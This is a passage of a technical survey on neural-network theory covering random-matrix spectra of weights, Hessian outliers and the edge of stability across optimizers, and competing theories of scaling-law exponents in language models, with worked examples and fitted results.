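A matrix with no information about the task would also agree with the random-matrix laws. The gap statistics are especially weak evidence about learning because they look the same before and after training. Departures from the Marchenko-Pastur law are more informative, and at least some of them reflect learning, since outlying singular vectors align with a layer's inputs. The bulk of the spectrum may still contain learned structure.

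In the 1000 by 500 matrix with θ = 0.8, just below the threshold for an outlier, the planted pattern changes each weight by about 0.036 on average, while the random weights have a standard deviation of 1. Yet for an input along v, the random part produces an output along u of typical size 1, and the pattern adds 25. A later layer that reads the output along u would easily detect the pattern, although no eigenvalue has left the bulk.

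Thamm and colleagues trained a network close to the kernel regime. After training, the second hidden layer's spectrum and singular vectors looked almost entirely random, but restoring the layer to its initial weights reduced accuracy from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones revealed large singular values with clearly non-random vectors, so the initial randomness had hidden what the layer learned. This method requires the initial weights, which users of a pretrained network may not have.

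Memorized labels can also be stored in the bulk. When Staats and colleagues removed singular values from networks trained with wrong labels, they found that the networks relied on intermediate singular values to reproduce those labels, even though the corresponding singular vectors looked random. Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random. If it copies those weights exactly, it has learned the task perfectly, but its weights still satisfy all the random-matrix laws.

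The singular values also cannot identify a feature, even when some are outliers. Rotating a layer's inputs or outputs leaves every singular value unchanged but changes which inputs the layer responds to or what it outputs. Two networks with identical spectra can therefore respond to different patterns. To find out what an outlier represents, a researcher has to examine its singular vectors together with the activations that real inputs produce.

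## Loss curvature and the edge of stability

Random-matrix laws also describe part of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves along them. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about the slope times s, plus λs²/2. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

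### A bulk and a few outliers

In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessians of very small classifiers, including one with a single hidden layer of 70 neurons trained on handwritten digits. Most eigenvalues lay in a bulk near zero, and the number of outliers often equaled the number of classes. Papyan's *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) found the same pattern in modern image classifiers across many datasets. His *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reviews the work in between, including a 2019 study by Ghorbani and colleagues that tracked the whole spectrum during training.

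The outliers come from one of the two parts of the Hessian. Differentiating the loss twice gives

Hessian = G + E.

G contains products of first derivatives of the network's outputs, and E contains the outputs' second derivatives multiplied by the current prediction errors. Papyan found that E has no outliers and accounts for most of the bulk, so the outliers come from G.

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class), G is built from the gradients that each example's loss would have if its label were class c, for every c. It is the average of the outer product of each gradient with itself, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to c. With K classes, the gradients fall into K² groups, one for each pair of true class and hypothetical label. Papyan's *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in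 the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces the outliers to the averages of these groups, which span at most K² directions however many weights the network has. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) recounts that Papyan eventually found K large outliers and a cluster of K(K − 1) smaller ones, or 10 and 90 for ten classes. It describes the reason for this structure as an open question and tries to explain it through neural collapse, a regularity in the last layers of classifiers that a later section covers.

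Random-matrix models reproduce the bulk better than the outliers. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) treats the Hessian computed on a batch of examples as a fixed true Hessian plus random noise that shrinks as the batch grows. The noise accounts for the spread of the bulk, but the outliers appear because the model assumes the true Hessian has them. The outliers are smaller and fewer at the start of training and in networks deliberately trained to predict badly, so they reflect learning, unlike the gap statistics of the previous section.

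But the number of outliers depends on the labels and is little help in explaining how a network tells the classes apart. A classifier of ten kinds of clothing and a classifier of ten digits should both have about ten outliers. The rule also has a limited range. A language model is a classifier over its vocabulary, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, K² is 2.5 billion, more than the number of weights in many such models.

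### The stability limit

The sharpness matters for training because it limits the step size, another name for the learning rate. Suppose the loss along one direction is ax²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so a gradient step of size η changes x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The distance shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200. A curvature of 190 multiplies x by −0.9 at each step, so x alternates between the two sides of the minimum and shrinks to 0.5 percent of its starting value in 50 steps. A curvature of 210 multiplies x by −1.1 at each step, which makes it 117 times larger after 50 steps. In many dimensions the component along each Hessian eigenvector evolves separately in this way, so gradient descent on a quadratic loss with no negative curvature is stable only if the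 sharpness is at most 2/η.

Neural network losses are not quadratic, and their curvature changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured how the sharpness changes during full-batch gradient descent. Their main example was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it rose to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

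The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling in the long run, although it often rose from one step to the next. A quadratic loss would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the sharpness started rising again at once and stopped at the new limit of 300.

They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared and cross-entropy loss, in a transformer trained on text, in deep linear networks, and in standard image classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Avoiding the edge can make training much slower. When the researchers simulated training one of these classifiers, a VGG network with batch normalization, with infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. Staying below the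 limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which takes the network to the edge, training finished in 329 steps.

### Each optimizer has its own limit

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients, whose weights shrink by a factor β at each step. At the stability limit, x alternates between 1 and −1. If the running sum has size m, then m = a − βm, so m = a/(1 + β). Each step has length 2, so ηm = 2 and the limit is a = 2(1 + β)/η. The same reasoning gives limits for other optimizers.

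| Optimizer | Limit on curvature | Value at η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum (described above) | 2(1 + β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum (a variant that looks one step ahead) | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 136 |
| Adam | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)) | 3,800 |

Adam, the most common optimizer for large networks, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Its limit therefore applies to a Hessian rescaled to match, called the preconditioned Hessian. The quadratic calculation is no longer exact, because the rescaling changes during training. Even so, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian settled near the calculated limit, which is 38/η for Adam with β = 0.9, and near the corresponding limits for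 seven related optimizers. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) includes the effect of momentum in the preconditioned Hessian, so that the limit is again 2/η. It uses this limit to predict sudden jumps in the loss, and confirms the prediction in a one-dimensional example.

Unlike gradient descent, which cannot stay in regions of high curvature, Adam can adjust its rescaling and move further into them, so the ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier report of a VGG network whose sharpness was 40 times higher after training with an adaptive optimizer than with stochastic gradient descent. Training at the edge of stability therefore implies low curvature for gradient descent but not for Adam.

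### Why training does not diverge

Damian and colleagues explained the stability in 2022 by including third derivatives of the loss. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w along the top eigenvector u, at a distance x that changes sign at every step. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at w + xu is approximately

∇L(w) + Sxu + (x²/2)∇S(w).

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out, but x² is always positive. On average, each step therefore also moves the weights by −η(x²/2)∇S, in the direction that lowers the sharpness fastest. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows until this term pushes the sharpness back below the limit. The oscillation then shrinks and the sharpness can rise again. This cycle is called self-stabilization.

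Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the oscillations instead of following each one. If a single direction is unstable and σ² is the average of x², the averaged path follows

dw/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇S.

At the edge, the sharpness stays constant along this path, which requires σ²/2 = −(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|². The oscillation therefore cancels the part of the gradient step that would have raised the sharpness and leaves the rest. Removing one component from a downhill step never turns it uphill, so the loss at the averaged weights cannot rise. The recorded loss is higher by Sσ²/2, which equals σ²/η at the edge, and this extra amount causes the visible jumps.

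Cohen and colleagues derive the flow informally and test it by comparing its predictions with the smoothed loss curves of gradient descent and RMSProp (Adam without momentum) on several practical architectures. The predictions are accurate over long stretches of training, but less so at large learning rates and with cross-entropy loss. The tested networks are small, and the theory covers only training on the full dataset. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved that gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. The stability limit is also proven for quadratic functions, while the rise of sharpness to that limit in real networks is an empirical finding.

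### When the sharpness misses the limit

Some networks never reach the edge of stability. In the infinitely wide kernel regime, the Hessian barely changes during training, so a network that starts below the stability limit stays there. Consistent with this, wider networks sharpened less in Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments, as did shallow networks and networks trained on easy tasks.

Cross-entropy loss also lowers the sharpness late in training. For a two-class classifier that assigns probability p to the correct class, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. As the network becomes confident, this second derivative shrinks and the sharpness falls, even though the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is still rising.

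Training on small batches changes the limit itself. Each batch has its own curvature aₜ, with average a and variance V. In one dimension, the average of x² is multiplied at each step by

(1 − ηa)² + η²V

When stochastic gradient descent minimizes a one-dimensional quadratic loss, the expected squared distance from the minimum stays bounded only if a + V/a < 2/η, where η is the step size and a and V are the mean and variance of the curvature across independently drawn batches. Noise in the slope adds only a constant contribution at each step. With η = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 50 between batches, the upper limit on the average curvature falls from the full-batch value of 200 to about 187. The variance depends on the data and the batch size, so this limit can't be computed from the optimizer's settings alone. Cohen and colleagues found no fixed value at which the sharpness settles in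 stochastic training, although larger steps and smaller batches both led to lower sharpness.

### Measurements on language models

Measuring the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the smallest step size along the optimizer's update direction that raises the loss. The search takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Dividing 2 by that step size gives the critical sharpness. For gradient descent on a quadratic, the critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it is at most equal to the sharpness.

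In small transformers trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step), the critical sharpness rose during training and then hovered below the theoretical limit. It rose again when the learning rate fell. In saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the critical sharpness fell early and then rose for the rest of training. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at that size, but weaker evidence that the model trained at the edge of stability. The learning rate was falling throughout, which raised the limit, so the sharpness could have risen without reaching it.

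In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for the edge more directly. They took more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on every batch with its quadratic approximation and simulated training at a range of learning rates. The local limit is the learning rate at which the simulated weights start to diverge. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

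Many checkpoints, but not all, were close to the limit. With small batches, the simulations after early training were stable at every learning rate tested. The edge appeared at different batch sizes across the five text datasets, and the batch size tended to be larger for datasets that allowed larger batches without a loss of quality. Large cuts in the learning rate took training away from the edge for the rest of the run, but after smaller cuts it sometimes returned. Very high learning rates took training well beyond the limit. At a peak of 0.04, the learning rate was about ten times the estimated limit, and the final loss was worse.

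Cai and colleagues had to correct for negative curvature before they could run this test. Along a direction with eigenvalue −5, each step of size 0.01 multiplies the distance by 1.05, so 100 steps multiply it by about 130. A smaller step size only delays the divergence. The Hessians of all their models had negative eigenvalues, usually less than a tenth of the sharpness in magnitude, yet actual training remained stable. They call this the edge of convexity. It held more consistently than the edge of stability, which disappeared at some batch sizes and learning rates.

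Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but singular values all equal to 1. When gradient descent runs on a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature 2/η, a step no longer lowers the loss, successive steps exactly reverse each other, and the dynamics are on the border of instability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon without momentum on models of up to 1 billion weights. A version of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off near 2/η. But in a model with 130 million weights, the point where a step stops lowering the loss came earlier, and successive steps were far from exact reversals.

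### What is universal about the edge

For full-batch gradient descent, the edge of stability is among the strongest universality claims in deep learning. It predicts that the sharpness, which is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, will be 2/η, where η is the learning rate, with no free parameters to fit. The claim covers convolutional, fully connected and transformer networks, provided that training would otherwise push their sharpness past this value. The claim for other optimizers is similar, but researchers have to find the right measure of curvature for each one.

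The shared value comes from the optimizer. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from a single starting point, using large batches and ten optimizers, each at a wide range of learning rates. The optimizers were plain stochastic gradient descent and variants of momentum. The effective learning rate is the learning rate times the total weight that the optimizer gives each gradient over time. For Polyak momentum with β = 0.9, that weight is 10. At the same effective learning rate, the loss and sharpness curves almost coincided for all ten optimizers until each approached its own limit.

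A convolutional network and a small vision transformer also became flatter at low learning rates and sharper at intermediate ones, but the shape of the curve differed between architectures. Progressive sharpening does not always occur, since runs at the lowest rates ended flatter than they began. The optimizer therefore limits how far the curvature can rise, but how it rises toward that limit depends on the architecture and data.

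There is no general explanation for why the curvature rises. Cohen and colleagues could not explain it in 2021, and the 2024 theory of averaged flows still assumes it. Lee and Lee identify conditions under which it rises, but do not derive the rise from an architecture and a dataset. A network with two weights shows one way it can happen. Suppose the output is uvx, the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Near u = v = 0 the sharpness is about 1, while at the solution u = v = 1 it is u² + v² = 2, because the output becomes more sensitive to each weight as the other grows. Larger networks also contain products of weights, but this does not predict how much a particular network will sharpen or explain why some flatten first.

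The same two-weight network shows how little the limit can determine about the learned function. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example and computes f(x) = x, but the sharpness is 2 for u = v = 1 and about 100 for u = 10 and v = 0.1. A step size of 0.5 sets the limit at 4, so gradient descent can settle stably only at solutions with u between about 0.52 and 1.93. This excludes many settings of the weights, but the remaining ones compute the same function. In larger networks the excluded solutions may compute different functions, but 2/η is not enough to tell which functions those are. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among simple empirical laws for aggregate statistics, separately from universal phenomena such as shared representations.

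### Step size and what the network learns

The step size can still affect which examples a network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two branches. One kept the step size. The other halved it, which doubled the sharpness limit and moved training away from the edge of stability. They compared the branches at equal step size times number of steps, so that the branch with smaller steps did not simply train less.

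They tracked four groups of 50 examples: typical images, ambiguous images near the border between the classes, images shifted far from their class average, and typical images with the wrong label. With squared loss, the branch at the edge learned the shifted and mislabelled images faster, and the other branch learned the typical and ambiguous ones faster. The averaged flow suggests a reason. The extra movement changes the loss of a group k at a rate of

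−(σ²/2) ∇ℓₖ·∇S,

where ℓₖ is the group's average loss. A group benefits when the steps that reduce its loss also reduce the sharpness.

Two further experiments support this account. Shifting each image by the same distance but in its own random direction largely removed the advantage, because the group's gradients no longer pointed the same way. With cross-entropy loss, the advantage moved to the mislabelled images, whose gradients stayed large after the network had learned the shifted ones. The trade-off also appeared in convolutional and residual networks, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. The shifted images were artificial, but unmodified training images far from their class average also tended to align more with the top eigenvector at the edge of stability (rank correlation 0.39, compared with −0.11 earlier in training).

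These differences are in the loss of groups of examples, and they can arise without any difference in hidden features. There is less evidence about features. In a small controlled setting, Kwag and colleagues found that the shifted examples reinforced the same ReLU neurons, and that rarely active neurons with large outputs emerged and fitted those examples. This links one kind of learned neuron to the dynamics at the edge of stability, but the link has not yet been shown in a network of realistic size.

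Kalra and colleagues trained a much larger model, OLMo-2 7B, further on mixtures of web text and mathematics, varying both the mixture and the learning rate. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was usually highest with mostly mathematical data and learning rates large enough to raise the loss on the original web text. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge was best preserved when the learning rate was too small to raise that loss. The best compromise used about 60 percent web text, close to the 70 percent that their curvature measurements had suggested.

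## Theories of the scaling-law exponents

Anyone who knows the learning rate can calculate the sharpness at the edge of stability. Scaling laws are about as regular, but researchers disagree about where their numbers come from. A scaling law is a power law that relates a network's test loss L to some measure of size X, such as the number of training examples, the number of weights or the amount of computation:

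L = L₀ + c·X^(−α).

Here α is the exponent, c is the coefficient and L₀ is the floor, the loss that remains however large X becomes. A language model has a floor above zero because it predicts the next word of a text, and the preceding words rarely determine that word. Multiplying X by 2^(1/α) halves the reducible loss, L − L₀.

Hestness and colleagues reported power laws in language modelling in 2017, with exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 for the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted 0.095 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.28 in 2022 to their Chinchilla experiments, which varied model size and the amount of text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, compare these figures and suggest that the 2020 value is low because the fit had no floor L₀, the loss that remains however much data is used. The slope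 of the total loss L on a log-log plot is α(L − L₀)/L, so if α is 1/3 and the reducible part makes up 30 percent of the loss, a fit without a floor gives about 0.1. A later refit of the Chinchilla data gave 0.37. Halving the reducible loss takes about 6.5 times the data at 0.37 and about 12 times at 0.28.

### Kernel regression

The best-understood theory applies to the kernel regime. Over a given data distribution, a kernel splits into modes, which are orthogonal functions φ₁, φ₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, assume that the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1−a) and that the target function's power in each mode, its squared coefficient y_k², falls as k^(−1−b). After training on P examples, the network's average prediction contains mode k with the coefficient

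y_k · λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P),

where κ measures the strength of regularization. The network learns modes with λ_k far above κ/P almost completely and misses those far below it. The crossover is at mode

K ≈ (P/κ)^(1/(1+a)).

The error is roughly the target's power beyond K:

Σ_{k>K} k^(−1−b) ≈ K^(−b)/b ∝ P^(−b/(1+a)).

Partly learned modes below K add an error of the same order, provided b is less than 2(1 + a).

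For a = 1, b = 0.5 and κ = 1, a network with 10,000 examples learns about 100 modes and has an error of about 0.2. With 160,000 examples it learns about 400 modes and its error is 0.1. The exponent is 0.25, so halving the error takes 16 times the data.

The exponent depends on both the data and the architecture. Changing the architecture changes the kernel's modes and eigenvalues, so a and b can both change on the same dataset. The exponent also depends on the regularization, because if κ shrinks as P grows, the network learns more modes and the error falls faster. A later section covers how the renormalization group treats corrections to this calculation.

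### Variance, resolution and the dimension of the data

Bahri and colleagues distinguish two regimes, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) summarizes them for model size. In the variance-limited regime, the dataset is fixed and the width m grows. The output equals its infinite-width value plus a random deviation of order 1/√m, and the average squared deviation adds a loss of order 1/m. The exponent is 1 for any dataset because the argument uses only the central limit theorem. Vyas and colleagues fitted width exponents far from 1, so this argument does not cover every approach to the infinite-width limit.

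In the resolution-limited regime, data are plentiful and the size of the model determines how finely it can approximate the target. Sharma and Kaplan link the exponent to the dimension d of the data manifold, the curved surface within the input space on which the data approximately lie. Suppose a model with N weights covers the manifold with about N small patches and fits a straight-line approximation on each. Each patch then has width of order N^(−1/d). For a smooth target, the error on a patch is of order the width squared, so the squared loss falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent is 1 if d = 4 and 0.25 if d = 16. Any architecture that works this way has the same exponent on the same data.

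### Discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues treat what a network learns as a long list of separate skills, which it acquires in order of how often the data require them. Suppose the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. A network that has the n most frequent skills loses in proportion to the total frequency of the others:

Σ_{k>n} k^(−α) ∝ n^(−(α−1)).

If the number of skills a model learns, n, grows in proportion to its number of weights, the exponent for model size is α − 1. If each skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, a model trained on D examples learns every skill with a frequency above some multiple of 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/α), and the exponent for data is (α − 1)/α. With α = 1.5, halving the reducible loss takes 4 times the weights or 8 times the data. The data exponent matches the kernel formula when a and b both equal α − 1.

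The theory predicts which skills a network of a given size has, as well as its average loss. Testing the theory requires identifying the skills and measuring their frequencies. Word frequencies cannot substitute for skill frequencies, because they fall roughly as 1/k in natural text. This corresponds to α = 1, for which the sum above shrinks logarithmically instead of as a power law.

### When features can move

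In the kernel regime, the loss falls with training time t by the same formula as with data. Gradient descent learns mode k after a time of about 1/λ_k, and with unlimited data the loss falls as t^(−β), where β = b/(1 + a). Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan found that feature learning increases this exponent for hard targets, meaning those with β below 1, and leaves it unchanged for easier ones.

A rough calculation for a network with two linear layers shows why. The speed at which the network's overall linear function changes is proportional to q, the squared length of the output weights. In the kernel regime q stays nearly constant. If training starts from small weights, the two layers grow together, and q grows like the length of the learned function's coefficient vector. The squared coefficient on mode k is y_k²/λ_k, which is proportional to k^(a−b), so after K modes

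q ∝ K^((1+a−b)/2).

This keeps growing if b is less than 1 + a, which is the condition β < 1. Let s be the sum of q over training time. It takes the place of t in the kernel calculation, so K ∝ s^(1/(1+a)) and ds/dt ∝ s^((1−β)/2). The solution is s ∝ t^(2/(1+β)), and the loss falls as

t^(−2β/(1+β)).

For a = 1 and b = 0.5, β is 0.25 and the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so halving the loss takes about 5.7 times the training time instead of 16 times. The data still determine a and b, but two networks with the same architecture and data can have different exponents if one learns features and the other does not.

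### A proposal that fixes the exponents

In all these theories except the variance-limited one, the exponent depends on the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current large language models form a universality class with fixed exponents, and that data and architecture mostly change the coefficients. Their formula is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where m is the width, ℓ the depth, and τ the training time measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Each term has its own proposed mechanism.

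### One third in training time

A language model ends with a softmax, which takes a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Liu and colleagues derived the exponent 1/3 from this operation. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) gives a simple form of the argument.

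Suppose that the correct distributions are sharply peaked, and that the network has already learned the right pattern of scores and only needs to make them larger. Let β now stand for the size of the scores, and let Δ be the gap between the two highest scores when β = 1. The network is uncertain only about inputs for which βΔ is of order 1 or less. If gaps close to zero occur with a nonzero density, these inputs make up a fraction of order 1/β, and the loss is proportional to 1/β. Gradient descent then increases β at a rate proportional to 1/β², which gives

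β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L − L₀ ∝ τ^(−1/3).

This argument does not involve the frequencies of words or skills. In one-layer test models, the exponent stayed at 1/3 when the inputs had a power-law structure. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, derive the same exponent for a one-layer classifier under seven assumptions, including Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. They warn that noisy or uncertain labels can obscure the 1/3 law. They also find that the classification error (the share of wrong answers) falls with exponent 1/3 at a fixed learning rate, but through a different mechanism involving gradient noise. If the learning rate falls as the square root of the number of steps, their formulas give exponents of 0.42 for the error and 0.17 for the loss, both measured in steps.

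The law also holds only while β is large but still far below its final value, the one that would reproduce the correct distributions. Treating the scores as independent Gaussian variables, Liu and colleagues estimate that for a language model's vocabulary, "large" begins at about 4.55 and the final value is at least 6.87. If the final value were close to that lower bound, β could grow by only about half, which is a narrow range for a power law. Real scores are not independent Gaussians, so these estimates could be too high or too low.

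Measurements on the Pythia models gave time exponents close to 1/3 at every size tested. But the output scores stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept following the same law. Liu and colleagues first attributed the later decline in loss to weights that were still changing direction. In a follow-up paper, they instead attributed the slow decline to the attention layers, whose scores also pass through a softmax. In the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the scores in some attention heads kept growing with an exponent near 1/3. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model to match another model's output scores without the final softmax. Its output scores levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing, and the tail of the loss still followed the 1/3 law.

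This experiment is good evidence that the output layer is not the only cause. The proposed location of the cause changed within seven months, while the exponent stayed the same. This fits a universality claim, but it also means that one cannot tell from an exponent of 1/3 which part of a network limits its training.

### One in width, one in depth

The width term comes from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. When many unit vectors are spread evenly through m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. An active feature interferes with the others in proportion to their overlap, which adds a squared error of order 1/m. This determines the typical overlap between features but not what they represent.

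In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to compress and reconstruct lists of features. When the model stored only the most frequent features, the loss followed the skills formula, with an exponent that depended on the feature frequencies. When the model stored all the features with overlaps, the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). It was therefore close to 1 for a wide range of frequencies but rose when frequencies fell steeply, reaching about 2 at α = 2. The fitted width exponent for four families of language models was 0.91 ± 0.04. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what causes the loss to scale in the network as a whole.

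For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most layers do similar work with partly independent errors. Averaging ℓ such errors leaves a squared error of order 1/ℓ. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, 99.6 percent of the tokens measured changed by similar small amounts in the middle layers, and the directions of successive changes were only weakly related. This counts against a rival account in which tokens follow a smooth path through the layers in small steps. A small residual network trained to follow such a path had an exponent near 1 early in training and eventually reached 3, so the exponent alone cannot distinguish the two accounts.

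*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the averaging account also does not explain why layers should be so similar. The paper cites a theory of linear attention by Bordelon and colleagues in which the depth exponent depends on the data.

### From three exponents to compute

A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ weights. For a fixed N, the sum c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and their combined loss falls as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token once and the learning rate and batch size stay the same, training time is proportional to the number of tokens D, so that loss falls as D^(−1/3). Training takes about C = 6ND operations. The best split increases N and D equally, each as C^(1/2), which gives

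L − L₀ ∝ C^(−1/6).

Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times the weights and 8 times the data, or 64 times the compute. With Liu and Gore's coefficients for Chinchilla, raising compute from 10¹⁹ to 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations lowers the reducible loss from about 1.09 to 0.55. The total loss falls only from 2.88 to 2.33, because about 1.79 of it is irreducible.

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, to reconstructed Chinchilla data and to Farseer, a family of models that another group trained. They mostly fixed the exponents at the proposed values, but also tried fits with the exponents free.

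| Models | Data kept | Time or data (proposed 1/3) | Width (proposed 1) | Depth (proposed 1) | Number of weights (proposed 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Most checkpoints of four models | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 points | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 points | 0.349 ± 0.009 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The evidence is strongest for time and data, and weakest for depth. In Farseer, the width is always proportional to the depth, so the fit cannot separate their effects. For Pythia, the width and depth coefficients and the floor come from the final losses of only six models. Two of the free exponents, 0.87 for width and 0.30 for the number of weights, are two or three standard errors from the proposed values.

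The fitted exponents also depend on which runs are included. Liu and Gore dropped the Chinchilla runs with the least data and the Farseer runs with the highest loss, because the formula should hold only after enough training. They set each cutoff where the fixed-exponent fit had the smallest uncertainty, which favours points that agree with the formula, and then tested the free exponents on the same points. An earlier free fit by Liu and colleagues, to about 200 Chinchilla points, gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01. This differs from 0.34 by several times the stated errors, so those errors understate the uncertainty.

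### What each theory calls universal

| Theory | Exponent | What systems share | What changes the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | b/(1 + a) in data | The formula | Data and architecture |
| Variance-limited regime | 1 in width | The exponent | Nothing within the regime |
| Data manifold | 4/d in weights, for smooth targets | The exponent, across architectures | Dimension of the data |
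| Discrete skills | α − 1 in weights, (α − 1)/α in data | The formula | Skill frequencies |
| Feature learning, hard targets | 2β/(1 + β) in time, with β = b/(1 + a) | The formula | Data, architecture and training regime |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 in time, 1 in width, 1 in depth | All three exponents | A change of mechanism, such as flat output distributions |

A matching exponent is weak evidence for any of these mechanisms. An exponent of 1 in width can come from superposition or from random variation between narrow networks. A data exponent of 1/3 follows from softmax training, but also from skills with α = 1.5.

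The theories could also apply to different stages of training. Liu and Gore cite a calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues that predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19 from the statistics of language, and say that this prediction agrees with early training. They suggest that data-dependent exponents hold while a model's output distributions are fairly flat, and that the exponent becomes 1/3 once they are peaked. Testing this requires changing the data, the architecture or the optimizer while holding the rest fixed, which the next section discusses.

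Even if the exponents were fixed, the coefficients would still have to be measured for each new family of models. They determine the best number of training tokens per weight for a given compute budget, which Liu and Gore's fits estimate at about 21 for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 ± 38 for Pythia.

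## Whether exponents change with architecture, data and optimizer

Researchers can test what sets a scaling exponent by changing one part of a training setup, such as the data, and measuring the exponent again. This is difficult because the fitted exponent also depends on the fitting method.

### Fitting problems

The usual formula for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study:

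L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. A researcher trains models of several sizes on several amounts of text and looks for the five constants that best match the losses.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models against model size, with and without a loss floor. Omitting the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times larger. They warn that the omission can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

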